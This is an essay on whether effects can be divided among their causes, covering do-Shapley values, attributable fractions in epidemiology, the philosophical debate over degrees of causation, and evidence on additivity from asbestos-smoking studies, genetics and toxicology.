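Suppose that half of 1,000 people smoke, nobody works with asbestos, and all the smokers and nobody else have stained fingers. At the risks found in the cohort, smokers develop lung cancer at a rate of 10 per 1,000 and the average rate is 5.5, so the difference to explain is 4.5. People with stained fingers also have a rate of 10. If we calculate values from the records, smoking alone, stained fingers alone and the two together each have a value of 4.5, so smoking and stained fingers each get a Shapley value of 2.25.

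*On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by changing the definition of a group's worth. In its *do-Shapley value*, a group's worth is the average outcome if somebody set the group's features to the given values and let everything else follow from that. The "do" refers to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for such an intervention. Staining everybody's fingers would not change the rate of lung cancer, so stained fingers get nothing and smoking gets the full 4.5.

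Jung and colleagues prove a uniqueness theorem for this version. Three of their four conditions are causal counterparts of Shapley's: the contributions sum to the outcome of setting every feature, a feature that never affects the outcome gets nothing, and features with the same effects get the same amount. The fourth condition, which is new, requires the contributions of any group of features to add up as closely as possible, by a weighted least-squares measure, to the outcome of setting that group.

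The shares can therefore be interpreted without imaginary orders, as the best additive approximation to the outcome function. For the cohort, the two numbers that sum to 34 and are as close as possible to the solo effects of 4 and 9 are again 14.5 and 19.5. Even the best additive approximation can be poor, though. This one predicts 14.5 extra cases from asbestos alone, when the true number is 4.

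The new definition also covers causes that affect one another. In the example illustrating Weitze's point about indirect effects, a poor diet directly causes 2 deaths and also raises blood pressure, which causes another 3. Imposing the diet on a population that eats well produces 5 deaths, because blood pressure rises too. Imposing high blood pressure alone produces 3, and imposing both produces 5. The diet therefore adds 5 deaths if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 3.5, and blood pressure's share is 1.5. Each gets half of the 3 deaths that pass through both.

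Someone might object that the diet should get all 5 because it started everything. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant, the asymmetric Shapley value, that uses only the orders that follow the direction of causation. In this example only one order would remain, and the diet would get all 5. But under this variant, equal partners no longer have to get equal shares.

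Epidemiologists have made the same change to the average attributable fraction. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, point out that improving people's diets would change what a later campaign against high blood pressure could achieve, both by preventing some strokes and by lowering some people's blood pressure. Earlier calculations included only the first effect. Ferguson and colleagues simulate the interventions one after another in a causal model of stroke, using data from 32 countries. They find that ignoring the second effect can distort the sequential fractions considerably but matters less for the average, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

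Estimating a do-Shapley value is difficult because every group of features requires its own intervention, and no one can carry out thousands of experiments on a population. A researcher can enter different inputs into a program that predicts salaries, but studying actual salaries requires a diagram of what causes what and a way to infer the results of interventions from the records. Parafita and colleagues train a single causal model on the data and simulate every intervention in it, instead of deriving a separate formula for each. In their example, age, education and seniority are causes of pay. A method that relies on records alone would, in effect, treat a degree as if it could change an employee's age, while another common method would ignore that a degree can lead to promotion.

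These versions measure the average effect of features. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, instead explain a single event, such as why the grass is wet after both rain and a sprinkler. Either alone would have been enough, as with the two campfires. They ask what would have happened in that case if some of its features had been different, and average over all orders as before.

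Shapley values can use the values a feature usually takes in the population as the baseline, instead of the feature's absence. A forest fire needs oxygen as much as it needs lightning, but oxygen gets almost none of the credit because it is almost always present. This fits how people explain fires, but it also means that the lightning's share depends on how common lightning is elsewhere, just as the first tap's share depended on how much water the tub usually held.

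## The case that causation comes in degrees

Every rule described so far divides a quantity, such as a number of cases or a sum of money, but a single death is not a quantity. If two people beat a third to death, it sounds wrong to say that one caused 70 per cent of the death, but many people would say that one was *more of a cause* of it than the other. Some philosophers conclude that causation comes in degrees.

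In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, Sartorio explains why it matters in the ethics of war whether causation comes in degrees. Jeff McMahan and Cécile Fabre argue that soldiers may not attack civilians, because civilians usually contribute very little to an unjust war. Their argument depends on some causal contributions being larger than others, which Sartorio denies.

The dispute is about particular events, such as one death or one fire. In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) argue that the causes of such an event do not differ in degree. But they find it plausible that general causes differ in strength, so that smoking could be a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity in the British population.

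### What could come in degrees

Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, argues that one cause of an event can be more of a cause than another, perhaps twice as much. One objection is that most theories treat causation as all or nothing. Demirtas replies that a belief is similarly either justified or not, yet some beliefs are better justified than others.

Demirtas adds that each main theory of causation involves something that varies in amount. If causing is transferring energy, a strong person who carries one end of a marble table does more than either of the two people sharing the other end. If causing is making a difference, Suzy, who picks 600 of 1,000 apples, does more than Billy, who picks 400. If causing is raising the probability of something, a rainstorm is more of a cause of a car accident than slightly outdated glasses.

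The apples are additive, so Hall would agree that Suzy's share is 60 per cent. Demirtas admits in a footnote that it is hard to see what a portion of a death would be. The same difficulty affects another example, in which a tank needs ten gallons of water, Suzy has seven, Timmy has three and nobody else has any. Demirtas thinks that Suzy is more of a cause of the outcome, although the tank needed both contributions. But the example contains two outcomes. The volume of water is additive, and 70 per cent of it is due to Suzy. The other outcome is that the tank has enough water, which is either true or false, and it would be false if either person's water were missing. Northcott's example of two lightning bolts works the same way.

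Demirtas argues more broadly that giving up degrees of causation would be a significant loss. Historians ask whether nationalism was more of a cause of the First World War than militarism, and courts ask whether an accident was due more to the rain or to a drunk driver. Demirtas thinks it would be surprising if every such question were about something other than degrees of causation.

### Counting the groups that needed an act

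Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proposed a measure of degrees of causation for indivisible outcomes in 2009. They start from a legal test, under which an act is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually occurred and were together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without the act. Although an act either passes or fails this test for a given set, one act can pass for more sets than another. Braham and van Hees therefore count the sets for which each act passes and divide that number by the total for all acts.

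We can apply their rule to the car that Able, Baker and Charlie push over a cliff, in the version where Able is the strongest.

| People pushing | Does the car fall? | Whose push does the group need? |
|---|---|---|
| Able and Baker | Yes | Able's and Baker's |
| Able and Charlie | Yes | Able's and Charlie's |
| Baker and Charlie | No | |
| All three | Yes | Able's |

Able's push counts three times and the others' once each, so the degrees are 60, 20 and 20 per cent, compared with Shapley values of 67, 17 and 17. Braham and van Hees do not use Shapley's rule because they reject its fourth condition, which concerns adding two games together. They say that combining two situations creates a new causal structure, and that there is no reason to expect the degrees to add up.

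They also had to decide which sets to count. Suppose that a committee passes a motion if its chair votes for it or if at least three of the other four members do, and that all five vote for it. If we count only sets in which every vote is needed to pass the motion, the chair gets 8 per cent and each of the others 23, although the chair can pass the motion alone and it takes three of the others to do so. Braham and van Hees therefore count, for each member, every set of votes that is enough to pass the motion but would not be without that member's vote. This gives the chair 48 per cent and each of the others 13.

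The result also depends on what counts as one act. In another of their examples, a firm dumps two litres of poison into a river, another firm dumps half a litre, and one litre is enough to kill all the fish. If each firm performs one act, the smaller firm's degree of causation is zero, because no set of acts that is enough to kill the fish needs its half litre. Braham and van Hees instead split the poison into five half-litre acts, any two of which would kill the fish, and the degrees become 80 and 20 per cent. They defend this by arguing that the smaller firm's poison would have mattered if the larger firm had dumped only half a litre. But these percentages are the firms' shares of the poison, which we could have found by measuring it.

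Northcott (2012), in *Partial Explanations in Social Science*, objects that the measure assumes a fixed "pie" of causal credit, even though several causes of one event can all be strong or all be weak. The measure also does not apply to outcomes that vary in size, such as a crime rate.

### How necessary, or how nearly sufficient

Northcott's own definition of a cause's strength is the outcome with the cause minus the outcome under some alternative. It applies to single events if the outcome is the probability that the event happens. *Weighted Explanations in History* (Northcott 2008) illustrates this with invented figures for the rise of the Nazis. With mass unemployment, Hitler's charisma and widespread anti-Semitism, the probability of a Nazi government was 0.8. Without unemployment it would have been 0.1, without the charisma 0.2 and without the anti-Semitism 0.3. The strengths of the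 three causes are therefore 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, which sum to 1.8. They need not sum to 0.8, because each is the drop in probability from removing one cause while the other two remain.

The British and the Prussians together defeated Napoleon at the battle of Waterloo. Northcott assumes that neither army would have won alone, so the definition gives the surprising result that each has a strength of 1, however many soldiers it brought.

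Baron and colleagues classify Northcott's definition as a measure of how *necessary* a cause was, although Northcott rejects the older practice of equating a cause's importance with its necessity. Alex Kaiserman instead measures how close a cause came to being *sufficient*. In his view, several events cause an effect collectively, the way several people surround a tree. None is more of a cause than the others, but one can contribute more to causing the effect.

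The two approaches can rank the same causes differently. Baron and colleagues imagine a forest fire that starts when lightning hits a tree. Oxygen was more necessary than the lightning, because no fire could have started without oxygen, while a careless smoker might well have started one if lightning hadn't struck. The lightning came closer to being sufficient, because a fire was very likely once it struck, while forests always contain oxygen and rarely burn.

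Some of this disagreement comes from a change of baseline. Suppose the actual probability of a fire was 90 per cent, and that it would have been 30 per cent without the lightning and zero without oxygen. The removal effects are 90 points for oxygen and 60 for lightning. If the baseline is a forest with neither, the solo effects are 30 for oxygen, because of the smoker, and zero for lightning, so oxygen still has the larger effect. Lightning has the larger effect only if the baseline is an ordinary day, with oxygen in the air and no smoker nearby. Lightning then makes a fire far more likely, and oxygen adds nothing because it is already there.

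Demirtas describes a harder case from Sartorio. A bird slows your bullet so that it can no longer kill anyone by itself, but the bird also dislodges a boulder, and the bullet and boulder together kill the victim. In a second story, you are one of many people who shoot the victim at the same moment, and any one of the bullets would have been enough to kill. Your bullet was necessary but not sufficient in the first story, and sufficient but not necessary in the second. Sartorio cannot say in which story you were more of a cause, and concludes that degrees of causation are an illusion.

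Demirtas finds this hasty. Utilitarians and Kantians sometimes disagree about whether an act is right, but hardly anyone infers that rightness is an illusion. The comparison seems weak, because utilitarians and Kantians offer rival accounts of one thing. Whether the victim would have lived without your bullet is a separate fact from whether your bullet would have been enough to kill, and we can accept both.

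In his reply, *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees* (2023), Joshua Goh objects instead that Sartorio has not done enough to show why causation only seems to come in degrees.

### Using the underlying quantities directly

In an example of Sartorio's, X, Y and Z each release ten litres of toxic liquid into a lake. All of X's stays there, all of Y's evaporates, and one drop of Z's remains. X seems more to blame than Z. Defenders of degrees can say that this is because X was more of a cause of the pollution. Baron and colleagues try to explain the difference in blame without degrees of causation. They say that X caused more of the pollution, and they think this explains the blame at least as well.

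When the effect is not an amount, they look for something else that varies. One attacker may have hit the victim harder, or one company director may have been more negligent than another. Suppose three bullies torment a child, and two of them would never have started without the ringleader. We could say that the ringleader was more necessary, therefore more of a cause, and therefore more to blame. Or we could skip the step about causation and go straight from necessity to blame. Baron and colleagues argue that we can always skip that step, because whatever makes one person more of a cause can explain the blame by itself. They call this "cutting out the middleman".

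As they recognise, a similar argument might eliminate causation altogether, by replacing it with whatever it consists of according to a theory of causation. So they also argue that nothing could serve as a degree of causation. Their example is their own paper. Suppose one author had the guiding idea, another put in most of the hours and a third wrote most of the words. The rankings might be as follows (I invented the lower places).

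| | Contributed most | Second | Least |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ideas** | A | B | C |
| **Hours** | B | C | A |
| **Words** | C | A | B |

A is ahead of B in two of the three rankings, B is ahead of C in two, and C is ahead of A in two. If we go by the majority of rankings, each author contributed less than one of the others, so nobody comes first.

Other ways of combining the rankings have problems too. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet four conditions at once. The method must work for any set of rankings, put one option above another if every ranking does, compare two options without regard to a third, and not simply copy one of the rankings. Baron and colleagues think any method that yields degrees of causation would have to meet all four, and conclude that there are no such degrees.

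A defender of degrees could reply that Arrow's theorem uses only the order of the options. If we also knew how many hours of work a good idea was worth, we could convert everything into hours and add it up. But somebody would have to choose the exchange rate, and nothing about how the authors wrote the paper determines it. Kaiserman accepts that there are several measures and that none is better than the others except for a particular purpose. Baron and colleagues ask why all of them should then count as degrees of *causation*. If each measured its own kind of causation, there would be far more kinds than the two Hall proposed in 2004, making a difference and producing an effect.

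### How people and scientists rank causes

In *Degrees of Token Causality*, accepted for a 2026 conference, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg reply that people do think about particular causes in degrees and that scientists find this useful. Baron and colleagues had suggested that people who rate a cause as middling in experiments may only be unsure whether it was a cause. Illari and colleagues point to an experiment about several businesses dumping waste. When more businesses were involved, people judged each one to be less of a cause, but they were no less confident in their judgments. Some were completely certain that a cause was weak.

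The ratings also vary in regular ways. In a cooking contest that a team wins if any member scores highly, people rate each of three high scorers lower than a single high scorer. If winning a prize requires both rolling a six and tossing heads, people rate the six as more of a cause than the heads. If either is enough and both happen, they rate the heads higher.

How much each event raises the chance of winning could explain the first of these judgements. The chance starts at 1 in 12, and a six raises it to 1 in 2, while heads raises it only to 1 in 6. But when either event is enough, each makes the prize certain, so they tie on this measure. The prize depends equally on both events in each game, so the ratings seem to reflect how unusual an event was as well as what it did. The ratings are good evidence of how people think, but they do not show that causation itself comes in degrees. Illari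 and colleagues say that they are not taking a metaphysical position.

In their argument from science, Illari and colleagues say that researchers usually have too many causes to consider. One map of the causes of obesity has 108 factors and about 300 links between them. Someone with diabetes who has an episode of low blood glucose needs to know which of many factors mattered most. Illari and colleagues describe a method that estimates how much exercise or a meal affected the probability, timing and severity of such an episode, so that patients can decide which of these they care about. They add that nutritionists score diets in several ways and still agree that poor diets cause disease, so a measure can be useful without being the only one.

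Both sides accept that causes differ in several measurable ways and that no single ranking covers them all. The patient uses the effects on probability, timing and severity directly, as Baron and colleagues recommend. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether to call these effects degrees of causation.

### Causing more of the pollution

Baron and colleagues' replacement for degrees of causation works only when the effect can be divided into shares, since saying that X caused more of the pollution than Z means comparing their shares. They expect it to work whenever the effect is quantifiable, but a rectangle's area is quantifiable and can't be divided into a share due to its width and a share due to its height. The comparison works for the lake because the amounts of liquid add up to the total.

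In another of their examples, one director loses a company a million dollars, another loses it 100,000, and the company goes bankrupt. The first director caused 91 per cent of the losses. But if the company could have survived losing 1.05 million, neither director's losses alone would have bankrupted it. Baron and colleagues have replaced the bankruptcy with the losses, much as Sober's particles replaced Jane's height. That is reasonable if we care about the losses, but it doesn't show how much of the bankruptcy each director caused.

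Ranking causes requires less than assigning each one a share of the outcome, so a ranking might be possible even where shares aren't. Suppose that factory A's waste kills 30 fish, B's kills 20, and C's kills none on its own but makes B's kill 40 more. If all three factories dump their waste, 90 fish die. A's waste alone kills more fish than B's alone, 30 to 20, but when all three dump, removing B's waste would save 60 fish and removing A's would save only 30. So even whether A was more of a cause than B depends on whether we imagine C's waste in the river.

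Adding B's waste kills more fish than adding C's, whether or not A dumps its own. Whenever one cause adds more than another to every combination of the remaining causes, it has the larger solo effect, removal effect and Shapley value. Hall could accept such a ranking, since it consists entirely of differences and doesn't assign an amount of the outcome to any cause. But it leaves A and B unranked, and it can't show that one cause was twice as much of a cause as another, which Demirtas wants to be able to say.

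## How often are causes additive?

Hall thinks almost no causes are additive. If most were, or came close, Hall's objection to shares would matter little in practice. Part of the case for Hall's view needs no data, because causes can combine in many ways, most of which are not additive.

### Why effects fail to add

The table gives an invented example of each of five common reasons.

| Why the effects do not add | First cause alone | Second cause alone | Sum | Both causes |
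|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The causes need each other.** Ten people fall ill only if they have both exposures. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **The causes can replace each other.** Ten people fall ill from either exposure. | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| **There is a threshold.** Each of two storms raises a river by 2 metres, and 10 houses flood once it has risen by 3. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **One cause acts through the other.** A poor diet kills 2 people directly and 3 by raising their blood pressure. | 5 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
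| **The causes compete for the same people.** Each of two independent hazards kills half of 1,000 people. | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 750 |

In the threshold example, the two storms' effects on the river level add up to a rise of 4 metres, but their effects on flooding are not additive. If the houses flooded after a rise of 1 metre, either storm would be enough and the second would make no difference. The height of the bank therefore determines whether flooding requires both storms or only one of them.

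Lassen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Deviations from genetic additivity driven by rare variants at biobank scale*, found a threshold in the genetic and medical records of about 400,000 people in Britain. Everyone has two copies of the gene *FLG*, which makes a protein of the skin barrier. The researchers detected no difference in lung function between people with one damaged copy and people with none, but people with two damaged copies had worse lung function.

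Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, illustrate one cause acting through another with an online video and an unauthorised copy of it. Suppose the original gets 1,000 views and the copy another 500. Without the original, all 1,500 views would disappear, and without the copy, 500 would. The removal effects sum to 2,000, which is more than the total number of views. Gao and Zhao would give the original's creator all the credit, but this doesn't follow from the figures, since the copier did bring in 500 views.

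Competing hazards are not additive because the second can kill only people who survived the first. The departure from additivity is greatest when researchers follow a group until everyone has died. Erren and Morfeld (2011), in *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, point out that an exposure which raises the number of cancer deaths must then lower the number of other deaths. If 200 of 1,000 people would die of cancer without the exposure and 300 with it, other deaths fall from 800 to 700. They fall because cancer kills 100 people before another cause can, not because the exposure protects anyone from other causes.

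Effects do add when each case of harm can come about in only one way. van Velthoven and van Wijck (2009), in *Additive and Non-Additive Risk Factors in Multiple Causation*, show that legal theorists who derived simple shares of liability had assumed this, for example by supposing that if one careless person causes an accident, the other does not. Suppose bad luck causes harm with a probability of 10 per cent, one person's carelessness adds 20 points, and another's adds 10 whatever the first person does. The total is then 40 per cent, and the first person's share is half. With only one careless person and a background risk, additivity is automatic, because the person's effect is defined as what they add to the background. This may be why "30 per cent of cancer deaths are due to tobacco" sounds unproblematic until someone names a specific cause within the other 70 per cent.

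### Smoking, asbestos and heart disease

The size of the interaction between two causes has to be found from data. Smoking and asbestos are a good test case because epidemiologists have measured their joint effect many times. The risks that Luo and colleagues used to divide responsibility for a worker's cancer come from a 1986 study by Hilt and colleagues. If the effects were additive, the risk with both exposures would have been 1.50 per cent (0.12 background risk, 0.83 added by smoking and 0.55 added by asbestos). It was 4.51 per cent, three times as high.

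The next table shows the risks as multiples of the risk with neither exposure. The second row comes from a 1979 study of American insulation workers by Hammond and colleagues, which *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* summarises. The last two rows come from *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk* (Ngamwong, Tangamornsuksan and colleagues, 2015), which pooled 17 studies. It left out Hilt's study because that study did not give the numbers of people without cancer. Ten of the 17 were case-control studies, which compare people who have the disease with people who do not.

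| Data | Asbestos only | Smoking only | Both, if the effects added | Both, if the risks multiplied | Both, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilt, 1986 | 5.6 | 7.9 | 12.5 | 44.2 | 37.6 |
| Hammond, 1979 | 5.2 | 10.9 | 15.0 | 56.1 | 53 |
| Ten case-control studies | 1.7 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| Seven cohort studies | 2.7 | 6.4 | 8.1 | 17.5 | 8.9 |

In the first three rows, multiplying the risks gives a better prediction than adding the effects. Adding is much better in the cohort studies, where the excess from both exposures was 1.11 times the sum of their separate effects (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.28), so the effects could be almost exactly additive.

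One reason to be cautious about the last row is that two of the cohort studies counted miners with low exposure to asbestos as unexposed. Such mistakes make interactions look smaller. In the invented cohort of 1,000 people, the interaction between smoking and asbestos was 21 cases. If a fifth of the people recorded as unexposed had in fact worked with asbestos, the recorded interaction would be only 16.8. Biology could also explain some of the disagreement. Markowitz and colleagues found that the effects of smoking and asbestos were roughly additive in North American insulation workers without asbestosis (lung scarring caused by asbestos) but more than additive in those with it.

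Single studies are often too small to show whether effects add or multiply. *Absence of multiplicative interactions between occupational lung carcinogens and tobacco smoking* reviews seven studies of asbestos. In two of them, the researchers found no significant departure from either rule. The two rules cannot both be exactly right if each exposure is harmful, so these two studies do not distinguish between them.

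Shares depend heavily on which row is right. Weitze's range for a cause's share runs from its solo effect to its removal effect. In Hammond's data, asbestos's share of the risk for a worker with both exposures could be from 8 to 80 per cent. In the pooled cohort studies, it lies between 19 and 28 per cent, which is narrow enough to be useful. Hall's thesis is much more damaging to the first range than to the second.

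Heart disease is harder to test directly because it has so many risk factors, but the Global Burden of Disease study's assumption that risks multiply implies a large interaction. If that assumption is right, high blood pressure accounts for 47.2 per cent of American heart disease deaths whatever people's cholesterol. If everybody had low LDL cholesterol, 71.5 per cent of the deaths would remain, and 47.2 per cent of those is 33.7 per cent of the original total. Lowering blood pressure would therefore prevent about 223,000 deaths if cholesterol stayed as it is and about 160,000 if cholesterol had already fallen. The interaction is the difference, roughly 64,000 deaths, and this estimate depends on the assumption that the risks multiply.

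### Adding logarithms

If risks multiply, their logarithms add, so a researcher can remove the interaction by switching to a log scale. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics text, demonstrates this with 1,000 simulated observations in which two causes multiply each other's effects. A test detects an interaction on the original scale, but on the log scale the estimated interaction is −0.018, with a standard error of 0.031, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

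Statisticians call such an interaction *removable*, but not all interactions are. As *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) explains, if a treatment helps men and harms women on average, no change of scale can make its effect the same for both. Even when an interaction is removable, the scale on which effects add may have no useful meaning. Taking the cube root of an outcome could remove an interaction, but a cube root is easy to interpret only if the outcome is something like a volume.

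The logarithm of a risk does have shares. Suppose, in round numbers close to Hammond's, that smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 10, asbestos multiplies it by 5 and both together multiply it by 50. Then

log 50 = log 10 + log 5

and smoking accounts for log 10 / log 50, or 59 per cent, of the increase in the logarithm. Asbestos accounts for the other 41 per cent. The order of introduction makes no difference, and the unit of measurement, which spoiled the same trick for the rectangle, doesn't matter either because these are ratios.

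But smoking's 59 per cent share of the log risk is not its share of the cases. Removing smoking from a group with 100 cases would leave 10, not 41, because the risk would fall from 50 times the baseline to 5 times. Removing asbestos would leave 20, not 59. Hall can therefore agree that smoking has a definite share of the log risk, but converting that share into deaths would require the kind of arbitrary division that the logarithm was supposed to avoid.

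### Exposures that rarely meet

Attributable fractions sometimes fail to add because of how researchers calculated them. In Erren and Morfeld's example, 20 per cent of a population has an exposure that doubles the risk of cancer, 30 per cent has another that triples it, and nobody has both. They calculate attributable fractions of 16.7 and 37.5 per cent, which sum to 54.2 per cent, but the fraction for both exposures together is 44.4 per cent (they print 44.5). They conclude that attributable fractions do not add even when no one has more than one exposure.

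We can check this by counting cases. Suppose there are 1,000 people and that the risk with neither exposure is 10 per cent.

| | People | Risk | Cases | Cases without the first exposure | Cases without the second exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither exposure** | 500 | 10% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **First exposure** | 200 | 20% | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| **Second exposure** | 300 | 30% | 90 | 90 | 30 |
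| **Total** | 1,000 | | 180 | 160 | 120 |

Removing the first exposure prevents 20 of the 180 cases, or 11.1 per cent. Removing the second prevents 60, or 33.3 per cent. Removing both prevents 80, or 44.4 per cent, which is the sum of the separate effects.

Erren and Morfeld got larger fractions because they applied the standard formula to each exposure as if the other did not exist. For the first exposure, this divides the 20 cases by 120, the number there would be in a population without the second exposure. For the second, it divides the 60 cases by 160. The two fractions are parts of different totals, so there is no reason to expect them to add up. Earlier in the article, Erren and Morfeld warn that the formula is reliable only if there is no confounding. There is confounding here, because nobody with the first exposure has the second, but three eighths of everyone else do.

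This shows that whether a total is additive depends on how many people have both exposures, as well as on what the exposures do to the body. It does not explain away the sums above 100 per cent for heart disease, since many people have both high blood pressure and high cholesterol.

Suppose a region of 100,000 people has the same risks as the invented cohort, and 20,000 of them smoke and 1,000 work with asbestos, including 200 who do both. The background accounts for 100 cases of lung cancer, the solo effect of smoking for 180 and the solo effect of asbestos for 4. The interaction adds only 4.2, because it affects just 200 people. Smoking's share of the 288 cases is between 62 and 64 per cent however we divide the interaction, which is precise enough for most purposes. The share of asbestos is less clear, because it ranges from 1.4 to 2.8 per cent, a twofold difference, depending on how we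 divide the interaction.

So two causes can interact strongly in each person who has both and still be almost additive in a population. This limits Hall's claim, because the burden of disease is a total for a population. But this applies only to pairs of causes that seldom occur together, and the most important risk factors are common.

### Genes and additive variance

The best evidence that many causes are additive seems to come from genetics. In a population, the *additive variance* of a trait is the part of its genetic variance that can be explained by a model in which each extra copy of a gene variant changes the trait by a fixed amount. Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008) conclude in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* that additive variance usually makes up over half of the genetic variance and often nearly all of it.

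Hill and colleagues draw some of their evidence from twins. Identical twins share all their genes and non-identical twins share half on average, so if gene effects add, non-identical twins should resemble each other half as much as identical twins do. If traits depend on particular combinations of genes, they should resemble each other less than that, because two siblings are less likely to inherit the same combination than the same single gene. Across 86 human traits, the average correlation was 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for non-identical twins, which is half. A shared environment could have hidden an interaction by making non-identical twins more alike, but Hill and colleagues think it unlikely that the two effects would cancel so closely.

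Genetic studies partly support additivity. *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families* reports that a search of about 2.6 million people's genomes found no statistically significant variants whose second copy affects education differently from the first. *Dominance is common in mammals*, by contrast, reports that such differences account for about a quarter of the genetic variance in pigs, rats and mice, though this average leaves out traits for which they account for little or nothing.

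None of this shows that genes *act* additively. Hill and colleagues explain why with a model of two genes, B and C, that have no consistent effects of their own. The trait has these values for people with two identical copies of each gene:

| | Two copies of c | Two copies of C |
|---|---|---|
| **Two copies of b** | 2 | 0 |
| **Two copies of B** | 0 | 2 |

Changing gene variant b to B lowers the trait by 2 in people with c and raises it by 2 in people with C. No change of scale could remove this interaction, because the effect reverses. If all four variants are equally common, none of the genetic variance is additive. But if B and C each have a frequency of 10 per cent, 88 per cent of the variance is additive, because almost everybody has c and B lowers the trait in those people. Most gene variants in a natural population are either rare or nearly universal, so most of the genetic variance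 can be additive even when many genes interact.

In *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance*, Monnahan and Kelly (2015) measured 11 pairs of genetic regions that affect the flowers of *Mimulus guttatus*, the yellow monkeyflower. The regions interacted a great deal, yet most of the variance was probably additive.

Huang and Mackay (2016), in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits*, add that the additive part is large partly because the method calculates it first. Geneticists fit the straight line, credit it with everything it can explain, and leave the remainder to interactions. Huang and Mackay instead fitted a pattern of interactions first. In simulations where genes really did act additively, the interactions still seemed to explain most of the genetic variance. For human height, the interactions explained slightly more than the additive pattern did.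 The split therefore depends on the order, as it does with smoking and asbestos. They also quote a textbook's warning that additive variance "does not carry with it the assumption of additive gene action".

Researchers who look for interactions directly do find some. Lassen and colleagues examined 21 genes in which damage lowers the level of the protein that the gene makes. In 6 of them, two damaged copies did not have twice the effect of one. In *A biobank-scale test of marginal epistasis*, Fu, Pazokitoroudi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a gene variant's effect on a trait depended on the rest of the person's genome. They tested 15,601 pairs of a trait and a variant known to affect it. Only 16 pairs showed an interaction under their strict test, but in 15 of these the interaction explained more of the variation than the variant did by itself. In *Interactions with polygenic background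 impact quantitative traits in the UK Biobank*, Ferreira, Hu and colleagues (2025) combined the other variants into a single score, which makes weak interactions easier to detect. They found 144 interactions, which affected 52 of the 97 traits they studied.

The dispute is therefore mostly about how large the non-additive effects are. *Open problems in human trait genetics* describes a common view that genetic effects are obviously not linear but that a linear model is good enough. That model may work less well for some traits than for others. According to *On the modelling of variance components in classical twin studies*, the heritability of height is about 0.8 in twin studies and about 0.7 in additive estimates from whole genomes. For body mass index, the figures are about 0.7 and 0.3. Interactions could explain this larger gap, but twin studies might also overstate how much of body weight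 is genetic.

Even if the additive variance were 100 per cent, it would describe differences between people in one population. As Lewontin and Sober argued about the analysis of variance, we cannot infer from it how many centimetres of anybody's height are due to their genes. Hill and colleagues' evidence is encouraging for breeders and for people who predict traits from DNA, but it has little bearing on Hall's claim.

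### Doses and small changes

Toxicologists often assume *dose addition* for chemicals that act on the body in the same way. They convert the dose of each chemical into the equivalent dose of a reference chemical and add up the results. If chemical B is half as potent as chemical A, then 4 milligrams of A and 8 of B are equivalent to 8 milligrams of A, and each chemical supplies half of that dose.

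As with Jane's height particles, these are shares of the harm only if every milligram does the same amount of harm. If doses below 5 milligrams did nothing, the two chemicals would cause harm only together. For radiation and many chemicals that cause cancer, regulators often assume that harm is proportional to dose. If so, a source that supplies half the dose causes half the extra cancers. But the assumption is difficult to check, because at low doses the extra cancers are too few to detect.

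For chemicals that act in different ways, toxicologists often use a model called *independent action*, which uses the same arithmetic as competing hazards. If one chemical makes 10 per cent of rats ill and another makes 20 per cent ill, together they make 28 per cent ill, because the second adds only 20 per cent of the 90 per cent that the first left healthy.

The 28 is close to 30. Effects nearly add when they are small, even if the causes multiply each other. Suppose the number of deaths is proportional to the product of two causes, and we reduce both by the same percentage.

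| Reduction in each cause | Sum of the separate falls in deaths | Actual fall in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1.99% |
| 10% | 20% | 19% |
| 50% | 100% | 75% |
| 100% | 200% | 100% |

The reason is that the interaction shrinks faster than the effects do. If x and y are the levels of two causes and f(x, y) is a smooth outcome function, then for small changes Δx and Δy the interaction is approximately

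(∂²f / ∂x∂y) × Δx × Δy

where the first factor, a second derivative, measures how quickly the effect of x changes as y changes. Gao and Zhao use this to explain why the interaction is a natural measure of how causes combine. If we halve both changes, each separate effect falls by about half but the interaction falls by three quarters.

Most policies change risk factors by a few per cent rather than eliminating them, and for changes that small the causes of disease are usually close to additive. This is probably the strongest reason to doubt that causes are almost never additive. The exceptions are thresholds, where the outcome function is not smooth. If a river is a centimetre below the top of its bank, neither of two 6-millimetre rises would cause a flood alone, but both together would.

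Small changes give each cause's share of the change, though, not of the whole outcome. We can build up the whole outcome from small, nearly additive steps, but the shares then depend on the route by which the causes grow from zero. The rectangle of 6 metres by 5 is an example. If its length and width grow in proportion, each accounts for half of every small addition, and so for 15 of the 30 square metres. If the width reaches 5 metres while the length is still zero, the width adds no area, and the length later adds all 30. The two routes give different shares even if we make every step as close to additive as we like.

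## Does a Shapley value answer a causal question?

If a cause's share depends on the route by which the causes grow from nothing, an obvious remedy is to average over the routes, as a Shapley value does. In his chapter in *Measuring the Global Burden of Disease*, Ned Hall grants that some people have found Shapley values "beguiling" but holds that they provide "no refuge" when causes are not additive.

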